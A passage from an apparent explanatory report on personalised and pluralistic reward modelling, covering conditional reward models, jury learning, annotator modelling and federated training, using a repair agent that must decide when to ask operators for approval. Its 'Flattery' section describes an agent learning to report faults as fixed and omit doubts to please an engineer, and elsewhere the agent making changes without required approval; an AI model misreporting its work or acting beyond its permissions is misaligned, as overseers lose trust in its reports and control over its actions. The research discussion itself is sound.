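The dataset has about 10,000 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The context is either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario from which the reader has to work out what matters. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The researchers also tested the models on Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset, which uses system prompts as context.

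| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| The Mistral model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

The last column is the fairest test of the trained model, because the other two use the kind of data it was trained on. Every model did better with criteria than with scenarios. This suggests that an operator should write "ask before every change" in its instructions rather than rely on "we are a bank" to imply it.

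Pitis and colleagues also show how an error in the context affects the score. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in satisfaction between two responses in the true context $c$. Let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the reward model's estimate of that difference, and $\hat c$ the context that the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

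The total error is at most the error the model would make with the right context, plus the change in its estimate caused by assuming the wrong one. Suppose a reward model scores every option perfectly for both groups but mistakes a bank for a start-up. The true difference in score between A and B is −3 for the bank, but the model estimates +3, so the error is 6. The difference between C and D is 1 for both groups, so the same mistake causes no error there. Identifying the customer correctly therefore matters most for choices where customers' preferences differ most.

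In a harder test, the researchers said they were collecting bad examples and told the models to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with people's usual preferences almost every time. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the Mistral reward model agreed with the usual preferences 64.8% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%, and the model trained on reversals 51.8%.

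### Inferring preferences from earlier choices

Many customers never write down what they want, but their past choices reveal some of it. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as five imaginary users would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile of each user from a sample of that user's choices, and the trained reward model received the profile as context. The reward model's accuracy averaged 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 69.6% with eight, 76.2% with 32, and 80.3% with the user's real profile. Without a profile, it was right only 31% and 37% of the time for two of the users, because its default assumptions conflicted with their tastes. For another user, accuracy rose only from 53% to 61% with a profile based on 32 choices.

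Variational preference learning represents each user by a list of numbers, called a latent variable. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads several comparisons by one person and puts out a bell curve over possible values of $z$. The reward model then takes a value drawn from that curve and uses it to score responses. Training maximises

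$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log P(a\succ b\mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the person's set of comparisons, $q$ is the encoder's bell curve and $p$ is a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. The expectation is higher when $z$ helps to predict the person's choices. The penalty, with its own constant $\beta$, discourages the encoder from storing details about the person that don't improve the predictions.

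The developer only needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed survey, without any retraining. The researchers tested the method on simulated users who always preferred the response with the higher rating on one quality. With two types of user, one choosing by helpfulness and one by honesty, the method's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. With four types, it was 61.5%, compared with 53.5%. The tests left out pairs on which all the types agreed, so the gain on everyday feedback would be smaller. The method still beat ordinary reward models when the researchers reversed a quarter of a new user's answers. With half reversed, the answers carried no information and accuracy fell to the ordinary model's level.

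Comparisons don't fix the scale of scores, so one user's scores might run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning would then give much more weight to the second user's preferences. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the probability that the response beats others from the data, given the same $z$. This is a Borda win rate for one user, so it always lies between 0 and 1. In their simulated robot tasks, the trained policy also received $z$, as the repair agent would need to, and choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance. Their experiments with language models covered only the reward model.

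PAL, a method from 2025, assumes that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared types. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as representing each user by a weighted combination of learned prototypes. In the repair example, the prototypes might be a pure start-up and a pure bank. For a customer with weight $w$ on the start-up prototype, A scores $3w$, B scores $3(1-w)$, C scores 2 and D scores 1. A wins if $w$ is above two-thirds, B wins if it is below one-third, and C wins in between. These are the same thresholds as in the pooled vote, but $w$ now describes a single customer. Training learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, so a new customer needs to make only enough choices to estimate the weights. Predictions will be poor for a customer whose wishes fit no mixture of the prototypes. Much of the evidence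 for PAL comes from synthetic data and from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between images, so there is little evidence of how well it works for agents.

PLUS replaces the list of numbers with a written summary. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model to summarise each user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations. The reward model receives the summary as context. The summariser learns by reinforcement learning while the reward model trains, so each adapts to the other. PLUS can use ordinary conversations, so a new user with some history doesn't have to fill in a survey. The researchers report that it improved accuracy by 11% to 77% over a standard Bradley–Terry model, and by 25% over the best earlier personalised method for new users and topics. The summaries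 also helped GPT-4o, which the researchers had not retrained. Its responses with them beat its default responses 72% of the time. For a bank, the main attraction may be that staff can read and correct a summary, unlike a list of numbers.

### Context that goes unused

Later tests showed that some of these models make little use of the information about the user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning can collapse back into an ordinary reward model. The encoder then outputs nearly the same bell curve for every user, which brings the penalty down to zero, and the reward model can still make reasonably accurate predictions from the request and responses alone. With four types of user, the variable collapsed at every penalty strength they tried, and a model of 3 billion parameters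 reached 57.0% accuracy, against 57.1% for an ordinary reward model. With two types and a suitable penalty, the variable did respond to users, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

To prevent collapse, Kim and Kim create an imaginary opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of that user's comparisons. When the encoder works properly, the bell curve for the opposite user has the same spread as the original user's, but its centre has the reverse sign. They add a term to the loss that encourages this pattern, and they also change how the reward model uses the variable. None of their tests showed collapse, and accuracy with four types rose to 61.6%. Training took about 2% longer.

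In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on reward models that receive a user's past comparisons as text in the prompt. They took cases where the model had correctly predicted a user's choice, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the past comparisons, and had the model predict again. The labels now described someone with the opposite tastes, but 85.95% of the predictions stayed the same.

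The models did use the text. On one dataset, adding past comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 53%. The researchers suspect the models used shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had answered. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would conclude that personalisation was working well.

Their own method, P-TTT, stores each user's preferences in a small set of weights. For each past comparison, it updates these weights $W$ by

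$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+}-k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction associated with higher reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the update, so the user's effect on later scores reverses. In the swap test, 77.8% of predictions changed. The rest presumably stayed the same because the shared part of the score outweighed the personal part. This can be the right result, since a user with unusual formatting preferences should still get an agent that doesn't delete customer records.

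The researchers also reran several earlier methods on small models. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Two simulated types | Four simulated types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
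| Kim and Kim's version | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| MRM, which mixes shared reward functions | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

PersonalLLM simulates users by mixing existing reward models in different proportions. MRM follows the same broad idea as PAL, and its results suggest that mixing a few shared components can work. The low figures for PLUS and the two variational methods conflict with the gains reported in their original papers. Wang and colleagues had reason to favor their own method, although they ran the original code for the others and tuned it according to the published guidelines. The tiny models may also have been too weak to use a written summary. Given these results, a developer has reason to run a swap test on its own reward model before trusting published gains.

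### Separating corrections from preferences

The methods described so far adjust everything to the customer, but some feedback should change the agent's behaviour for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, which splits each feedback message into parts and sorts them into three kinds. A "Fix" is something any valid answer to the original request would need, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy the user would have liked. "Null" covers everything that gives no reliable guidance, such as an unrelated new request.

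SLIFT adds two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen language model instead of using a reward model. One set, the Generalist, learns from the Fixes and changes the default behaviour. The other, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft, then either leaves the draft unchanged or specifies changes for the Generalist to make.

On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 rose from 49.2 to 51.9 with the Generalist alone and to 55.9 with the Generalist and Specialist together. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral3 rose from 49.8 to 51.4 and then 53.2. The best rival method that trained on the same feedback scored 49.6 with Qwen3 and 49.3 with Ministral3. Training both the Fixes and the Specs into Ministral3's default behaviour gave a score of 51.1, about the same as discarding the Specs.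 The Specialist needed examples of when to do nothing. Without them, Ministral3's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

Real feedback is harder to learn from than simulated feedback. In logs of real conversations, Qwen3 classified only 19% of the parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. A separate AI annotator judged that 97% of the simulated tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 50% of the real ones. Training on the real logs raised Ministral3's win rate on similar requests by only about one percentage point.

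The sorting depends on what the request includes. Suppose a bank's engineer tells the repair agent, "You should have asked before changing that." If the request mentions the bank's approval rule, asking was part of a valid answer, so the complaint is a Fix, and the Generalist can learn to follow approval rules when they appear. If the request doesn't mention the rule and SLIFT still labels the complaint a Fix, the agent may start asking start-ups for approval too. Labelling it a Spec wouldn't help, because the Specialist receives only the request and the draft, so it has to make the same decision for a start-up that sends the same request.

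### Missing, wrong or scarce context

A conditional model still needs a default for customers it has no information about. If the developer trains that default by leaving the context out of some records, the pooled vote determines it again, and it could be A. It would be safer for the developer to choose C as the default and require clear evidence before the agent uses A.

Wrong context can be worse than none. Suppose software guesses the type of operator correctly 95% of the time, and the agent chooses A or B accordingly. Banks then average 2.85 points, compared with 2 under C. Guessing beats C on average whenever it is right more than two-thirds of the time. But at 95%, a bank still gets unapproved changes in one incident out of 20, and the average score doesn't reflect how serious those changes are. So inferred context seems good enough for choosing the length of an incident report, but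 permission to change a live system should depend on a setting that the operator has confirmed.

Another problem is that small operators produce little feedback. Thirty-two comparisons were enough to learn most of an imaginary user's profile, but a small bank may have only a few serious incidents a year, and its engineers won't have compared the options in each one. A survey can supply some of the missing information. The developer can also use data from similar operators, perhaps through federated training if they won't share their records. The less feedback an operator has given, the more its scores will depend on what similar operators wanted.

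### Group labels as context

Feedback is easy to label by country. Oh and colleagues trained reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using ratings from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in many countries. A general reward model predicted the seven countries' preferences with an average accuracy of 58.6%. Training it further on each country's data raised the average to 62.1%.

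They then tried training on only the comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. Accuracy on such comparisons rose to 63.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The models had learned what set each country's raters apart and applied it even where those raters agreed with everyone else. This is close to stereotyping, and it could easily happen with operators too. A developer who trained a "bank" model only on the cases where banks differ from start-ups might get an agent that asks permission even for routine actions, such as reading a log file.

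The researchers' solution gives less weight to a comparison the more strongly the general model disagrees with it:

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\mathrm{glo}}(y_+)-r_{\mathrm{glo}}(y_-))/\beta},\,1\right)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the general model's score, $y_+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_-$ is the other one. Combined with milder filtering, the weighting raised the average to 63.4%. The largest gain over ordinary training on a country's data was for Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7% with one version of the method. The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers started from Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model. Its average was 62.6% before training on country data, 62.9% after ordinary training and 63.0% with the weighting.

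The weighting also reduces the influence of a group's most distinctive views. In the pooled vote at 60–40, A's score is 0.64 higher than B's. With $\beta = 1$, a bank's judgement that B is better than A would therefore get only $e^{-0.64}$, or 53%, of the weight of one the pool agreed with. This makes sense if strong disagreement usually means a rater made a mistake, but banks really do prefer B. Even the best version predicted only 28.7% of the comparisons on which a country's raters disagreed with the general model.

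A person's country is also a rough guide to what they want. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities, and that people could use the same technique to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region. All their data was in English, including that from Chile, Mexico and Israel. "Bank" is probably a better label for the repair agent than a nationality, because regulation gives banks a common reason to want approval. But a bank's research team may want A on its test servers, so the agent should let an operator's instructions override the label.

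### Flattery

A reward model that learns what each person approves of may also learn to reward what that person likes to hear. Suppose an engineer approves every report that a fault is fixed and rejects every report that expresses doubt. In pooled training, feedback from engineers who check the system afterwards can outweigh these judgements. A personal reward model is trained only on this engineer's judgements, so it scores confident reports higher and the agent learns to write them. Similarly, a separate model fitted to each of the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study could learn to score such commands highly.

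The accuracy figures above can't show this problem, because they count agreement with the user as success. In the test with two simulated user types, one type picks the more helpful response even when the other response is more honest, and a reward model is scored as correct for learning that this user will accept less honesty. The test with instructions to prefer bad responses also counts obedience as correct, but a developer would not want a reward model to favour deleting records just because an operator's prompt called for it.

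One remedy is for the developer to use a shared score for accuracy and damage, and let the operator's context affect only the remaining choices, such as how often the model asks for approval. Someone then has to decide which choices to leave to operators. An operator should clearly be able to have the model ask before every change, but not to have it leave failed repairs out of its report, even if every engineer there prefers that.

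### Several parties in one context

Conditioning separates customers, but it doesn't settle disagreements among people with the same context. The Borda theorem applies again within each value of $z$. Suppose a bank's engineers rank the options as start-ups do, while its compliance staff rank them as banks do. If engineers supply 70% of the bank's comparisons, because they use the agent every day and compliance staff rarely do, a reward model conditioned on this bank ranks A first, and the bank's model would break the bank's rules.

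Giving each user a separate context makes this worse. The agent would act without asking whenever an engineer was in charge, and ask first whenever a compliance officer was. The bank needs its written policy to override both users' preferences, and predicting those preferences more accurately would not give the policy that authority.

The payment service that a start-up shares with a bank is an even harder case, because no single policy covers both companies. Even perfectly predicting each company's verdict would not determine which repair the agent should make.

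## Modelling individual judges and choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer choose whose verdicts count and how much. The developer models each judge, chooses a panel of these modelled judges and combines their predicted verdicts. For example, if a start-up and a bank share a payment service, the developer can choose how much weight to give each side's verdicts on a repair. Jury learning grew out of older methods for handling disagreement between annotators, the people who label training data. The oldest of these methods assumed that annotators disagree because some of them are wrong.

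### Estimating who is reliable

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were interested in mistakes in patient records. They wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors, even when nobody knew the true answer. Their method assumes that every item has one true label and alternates between two steps. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, the first step estimates how likely each label is to be the true one:

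$$P(\text{truth}=k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(\ell_j \mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, and $\theta_j(\ell_j \mid k)$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives the label $\ell_j$ when the truth is $k$. The second step uses the probabilities from the first step to re-estimate $\pi$ and every judge's error rates. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

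Modelling individual judges works well if there is a correct answer. In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), this method recovered the correct label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did.

It goes wrong when judges disagree on principle. Suppose three judges from start-ups and two from banks mark ten of the agent's repairs as acceptable or unacceptable. All five accept two harmless changes and reject four that broke something. In the other four, the agent made a sound change without asking, so the start-up judges accept it and the bank judges reject it.

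If the method starts from the vote shares, each disputed repair has a 60% chance of being acceptable. On that assumption, the start-up judges recognise every acceptable repair, while the bank judges wrongly reject 55% of them. A bank judge's rejection then counts for less, so the chance that the disputed repairs are acceptable rises to 91%, and to 99.9% after one more round. The method finally estimates that start-up judges never make a mistake and that each bank judge wrongly rejects two-thirds of acceptable repairs, even though the bank judges applied their rule perfectly every time.

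Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same pattern in real safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In one dataset, more than 100 people rated each conversation and many disagreed, yet the method gave a single true label a probability of over 99% for 98% of the conversations. Its estimates also implied that raters recognised a safe conversation little more often than chance. Kohli points out that this doesn't prove the raw votes were right, since someone who believes each conversation has a single true label would want the disagreement removed.

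Even when a question has a correct answer, the method can treat the wrong people as reliable. If the testers in Anthropic's study had each judged many dangerous commands, the method would probably have marked the careful minority as unreliable.

### Keeping the proportions and the people

A soft label records how judges split. If 60% of judges accept a repair, the training target is 60% "acceptable" and 40% "unacceptable", and the loss is lowest when the model predicts those shares. Kohli tested soft labels on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The model's uncertainty about a pair had a correlation of 0.64 with human disagreement after training on soft labels, and 0.49 after training on majority labels. A simpler alternative, adding the same amount of uncertainty to every label, did no better than majority labels.

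Soft labels need more judges per pair than the three to five in most datasets. With ten judges, Kohli's models got 91% of the possible improvement in matching the splits, but only 74% in identifying which pairs divided people. The second measure took 20 to 50 judges to level off. Like distributional reward models, soft labels don't record who disagreed.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained networks to predict each annotator's own label, partly because majority labels can contradict each other when different people label different items. For example, if start-up judges and bank judges disagree about unapproved changes, and two start-up judges and one bank judge review one such change while two bank judges and one start-up judge review an identical one, the majority labels will be opposite even though every judge was consistent.

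The study compared three designs. One trains a separate model for each annotator, which is slow. Another uses a single network with one output per annotator. The third, the multi-task design, shares the layers that process the text but gives each annotator a small layer of their own. The shared layers learn from everyone's labels, while the small ones capture individual differences. The tests used social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech and comments that 82 people had labelled for six emotions. The multi-task network matched or beat a model trained on majority labels in all seven tasks. Disagreement among the labels it predicted for different annotators also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

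Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, however, reached a decision by taking a majority vote of all the annotators' predicted labels. This leaves the same people in control as before, though a developer could use a different rule.

### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose which annotators vote. Their model resembles the recommender systems that predict how a viewer will rate a film, except that nobody has rated the new item yet, so the prediction has to rely on its text. The model combines a representation of the text with one of the groups an annotator belongs to and one of the individual. The group information helps when a person has labelled few items, and the individual information captures how that person differs from the group. The full procedure is:

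1. Train the model on the individual labels of every annotator.
2. Set the composition of the jury, for example six seats for start-ups and six for banks.
3. Draw annotators at random to fill the seats, and predict how each would rate the new item.
4. Average the twelve predicted ratings to get this jury's verdict.
5. Repeat the draw, say 100 times, and take the median of the juries' verdicts.

This last step gives a "median of means". If the model is badly wrong about a few annotators, its errors distort the averages of the juries they sit on but hardly move the median. Taking the median doesn't help if the model is wrong about most annotators in the same way. The range of verdicts also shows how much the result depends on which annotators were drawn.

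For the repair agent, the choice of seats can determine the result. Suppose that start-ups now send three-quarters of the repair requests, and that banks would bear three-quarters of the losses from bad changes. On the earlier scale of 0 to 3 points, the average scores are:

| Basis for the seats | Start-ups | Banks | A | B | C | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 9 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | A: act without asking |
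| Equal | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | C: ask before irreversible changes |
| Share of losses | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 | B: ask before every change |

Nobody's opinion differs between the rows. Each basis also sounds reasonable, which makes the choice hard to settle by argument.

Real groups are less uniform than this. If a third of start-up judges rank the options as banks do, perhaps because their companies handle payments, the jury with nine start-up seats will usually include about three such judges. C then wins outright in about 71% of the sampled juries and ties for first in another 22%, while A wins outright in 3%. The verdict changes from A to C because the method models individuals instead of assuming that everyone in a group agrees.

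The jury's composition can also depend on the item being judged. Gordon and colleagues call this a conditional jury, and in their example women get more seats when a comment concerns women's rights. A developer could give banks nine seats when the failing system holds account balances, and give start-ups nine when it is a test server. This resembles a conditional reward model, but the rule sets who judges, and customers can read and object to it.

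Another extension searches for the smallest change of jury that would reverse a verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ holds now and $p^*_k$ the number it would hold in the new jury, the search minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2$$

while keeping the total at twelve and requiring a different verdict. Take the jury with nine start-ups and three banks, which chose A. Moving one seat to the banks leaves A and C tied at 2 points, and moving a second makes C the winner. The equal jury's choice of C is a little more secure, since it takes three moved seats to replace it with A or B. A developer could send narrow verdicts to a person for review.

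### The original evaluation

Gordon and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic.

An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that used only each person's group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and the full model reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The average rating of ten people was easier to predict, with an error of 0.41 for the classifier and 0.27 for the jury model.

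They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design twelve-person juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. White people made up 74% of the original annotator pool. The proportion of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries as in that pool, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. When predicting these jurors' ratings, the ordinary classifier had an average error of 1.05 and the jury model 0.62.

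The juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on about 14% of comments, mostly ones that divided annotators more than usual. But the juries differed from the classifier in both the panel and the prediction method, so some decisions may have changed only because the jury model was more accurate. Running the jury model with the dataset's own mix of annotators would have separated the two effects.

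### Predicting individuals and averages

Later work confirms that a person's past judgements predict their new ones much better than their demographic group does. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which 15 teams predicted soft labels, individual labels or both. The top three teams produced their soft labels by predicting each annotator's labels and combining them. Examples of a person's earlier labels greatly improved the winning system's predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference.

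Individuals were still hard to predict. On a dataset about irony with 506 annotators, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested models on people they had never seen, and found that adding demographic attributes to the text barely improved predictions. So knowing that an engineer works at a bank may not help much in predicting their vote, though a bank's rules probably shape opinions on approval more than age or gender shapes opinions on irony.

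Averages are easier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Telling language models about an annotator's background did not reliably improve predictions of that person's rating. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated a text, the same information cut the squared error of the untrained models from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. They explain this with a formula:

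$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m - m)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m-\bar p)^2\big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $m$ is the average rating of $n$ people, $\hat m$ is the predicted average, $\bar p$ is the average expected from the text and the people's backgrounds, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their individual quirks. If the quirks are independent, they add a variance of $\sigma^2$ to a single juror's rating but only $\sigma^2/12$ to the average of twelve jurors. A developer can therefore predict a jury's average fairly well without predicting any member well. Errors that affect a whole group remain in $\hat m - \bar p$ however many jurors there are.

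*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) adapts juries to the training of language models. Each juror is a reward model of one person, built by weighting a fixed set of shared scoring functions to fit that person's comparisons. The developer recruits new people at regular intervals and removes jurors after a set number of rounds. With 20 recruits a month and a six-month term, the jury would have 120 members. Rotation could suit the repair agent, because a serious outage may change what engineers everywhere think about approval. The experiments are only a proof of concept. They used jurors drawn at random from the relevant groups and did not test the rotation.

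### Juries of AI models

Researchers also use "jury" for a panel of language models that scores another model's output. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores that three models from different companies gave to AI-written diagnoses. The models' scores generally agreed with human expert panels' scores but were consistently stricter. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), one of the juries combined models with opposite biases so that the biases might cancel out in a majority vote. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks the judges for each item by their predicted reliability, and finds that its juries do worse on long and complex text.

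These panels address mistakes, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that three or four models from different families were enough to choose reliably between answers to reasoning problems. When the models shared a misconception, however, they all chose the wrong answer. Such a panel could check whether the repair agent's command would delete a table. But it couldn't settle whether the agent should ask first, even with a model from another company added, because none of its members would represent a bank.

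### Simulated members of a group

A developer with no labels from a group can prompt a language model to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tried this with 23 open models that rated the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness of texts. In models trained to follow instructions, these prompts moved ratings slightly closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The loss of agreement was greatest for offensiveness.

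The models seemed to rely on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Versions of the models from before instruction training moved closer to every group. If models stereotype occupations in the same way, a simulated compliance officer may object to changes that a real one would approve.

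Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use simulated people to estimate how a whole country would answer a survey question. Their system builds demographic groups from public statistics and generates several perspectives for each. It then predicts an answer for every perspective, averages the answers within each group and combines the group results. On questions from 131 countries, its estimates were 8% to 26% closer to the real answers than those of an earlier method that used one model per broad community. Generating several perspectives per group instead of one cut the error for individual groups by 30%.

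Wu and colleagues also found that giving every group equal weight matched the real national answers slightly better than weighting by population, which is surprising because a real survey counts people, not groups. They link this to predictions tending to be less accurate for larger groups, whose errors had less effect under equal weighting. Equal weighting can therefore be more accurate without being fairer, and the researchers say it is not a universal rule of fairness. A developer who gives banks half the seats on a jury needs a separate argument for doing so.

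### The dispute over who picks the jury

The most obvious objection to jury learning is that whoever assigns the seats can choose the verdict. In the repair example, a developer could find a respectable basis for choosing a jury that favours A, B or C. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could leave out a group on purpose, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries. They compare this to the right of parties in American courts to challenge the improper removal of a juror.

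They reply that ordinary training also has a jury, but an undisclosed one. The toxicity classifier's jury was 74% White because of who labelled the data. When start-ups supply 60% of the comparisons for a reward model, they hold 60% of the jury seats, although nobody chose that share. AI judges have a default jury too. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without a demographic prompt agreed most closely with White and college-educated annotators. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that, on three of four datasets, models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

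This reply seems right but incomplete. A developer who rejects juries still has to weight people's judgements somehow, and an open choice is easier to criticise than a hidden one. But the reply doesn't justify any particular allocation of jury seats, and publishing the allocation achieves little if the people who object can't change the result.

The objection about consent also remains, because someone who agreed to label 20 comments did not agree to have a model's predictions counted as their votes for years afterwards. Real jurors hear evidence, argue and change their minds, whereas the model only extends each person's past labels to new cases. To choose jurors, the developer needs personal information, which may include sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it could leak. Wu and colleagues say that their estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people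 affected. More modestly, a developer could run the simulated jury first and take the contested cases to real customers.

Group labels are another weak point, since most disagreement occurs within groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids labels by clustering annotators according to how often they agree, then training a model to predict each cluster's view. This did better than using majority labels or modelling every annotator separately, and it needed fewer resources than the latter. For the repair agent, it would probably group start-ups that handle payments with the banks. The drawback is political, because a cluster, unlike the banks, is not a group that customers recognise or that can send a representative to complain.

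Evidence is mixed on whether a model will be least accurate for rare groups, which is another worry critics raise. Of the four racial groups whose results Gordon and colleagues report, the smallest, Hispanic annotators (424 people), had the lowest error, at 0.57. The error for Black annotators was 0.65, slightly higher than for White annotators but far lower than the ordinary classifier's 1.12. All of these annotators had labelled at least 20 comments. Rare combinations of characteristics were more likely to be missing altogether, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the jury seats moderators requested because the dataset had too few matching people.

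Simulated people could fill empty seats on the jury, but the prompts in Occhipinti and colleagues' test did the most harm to the minority groups a developer would most want to add. A small bank with unusual rules would do better to have its own staff judge some of the agent's repairs. The developer would then need both the judgements and the bank's name, which the bank may be unwilling to share.

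## Pooling feedback from organisations that keep their data separate

Besides a verdict on the agent, a bank's record of a repair may include the names of internal systems, the commands the agent ran and customers' account details. Even if sharing all this is legal, the bank may not want a developer that also serves its competitors to have a list of its outages. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons in *Federated Agent Optimization* why companies tend to keep their experience with agents to themselves. Federated training lets organisations improve a shared model while their raw records stay on their own computers.

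### What an organisation keeps and what it sends

In the standard method, federated averaging, the developer's server sends the current reward model to the organisations taking part. Each one trains its copy for a few steps on its own comparisons and sends back the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

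Here $\theta$ is the shared model's weights, $\Delta_k$ is the change from organisation $k$, $n_k$ is the number of comparisons it holds, and $n$ is the total. Recent experiments mostly freeze the language model and train a small set of added weights. Yang and colleagues report that one such update is about 76 megabytes.

In other designs, the server sends the AI model's responses to each organisation, which scores them with its own reward model and returns only the scores, not weights.

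### Weighting by rating or by organisation

The fraction $n_k/n$ in the formula gives every comparison the same weight, but a developer could as easily give every organisation the same weight. Suppose one start-up platform sends 9,000 ratings of the repair agent and nine banks send 100 each. The platform has 91% of the weight if every rating counts equally, and 10% if every organisation does.

If the ratings are comparisons, the winner of the pooled vote depends on how they are weighted. If every rating counts equally, A (act without asking) wins, because start-ups have more than two-thirds of the weight. If every organisation counts equally, B (ask before every change) wins, because banks have more than two-thirds of the weight. If the developer splits the weight equally between start-ups and banks, C (ask only before irreversible changes) wins. These results hold exactly if each organisation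 takes one training step per round on all its data, and roughly if it takes several.

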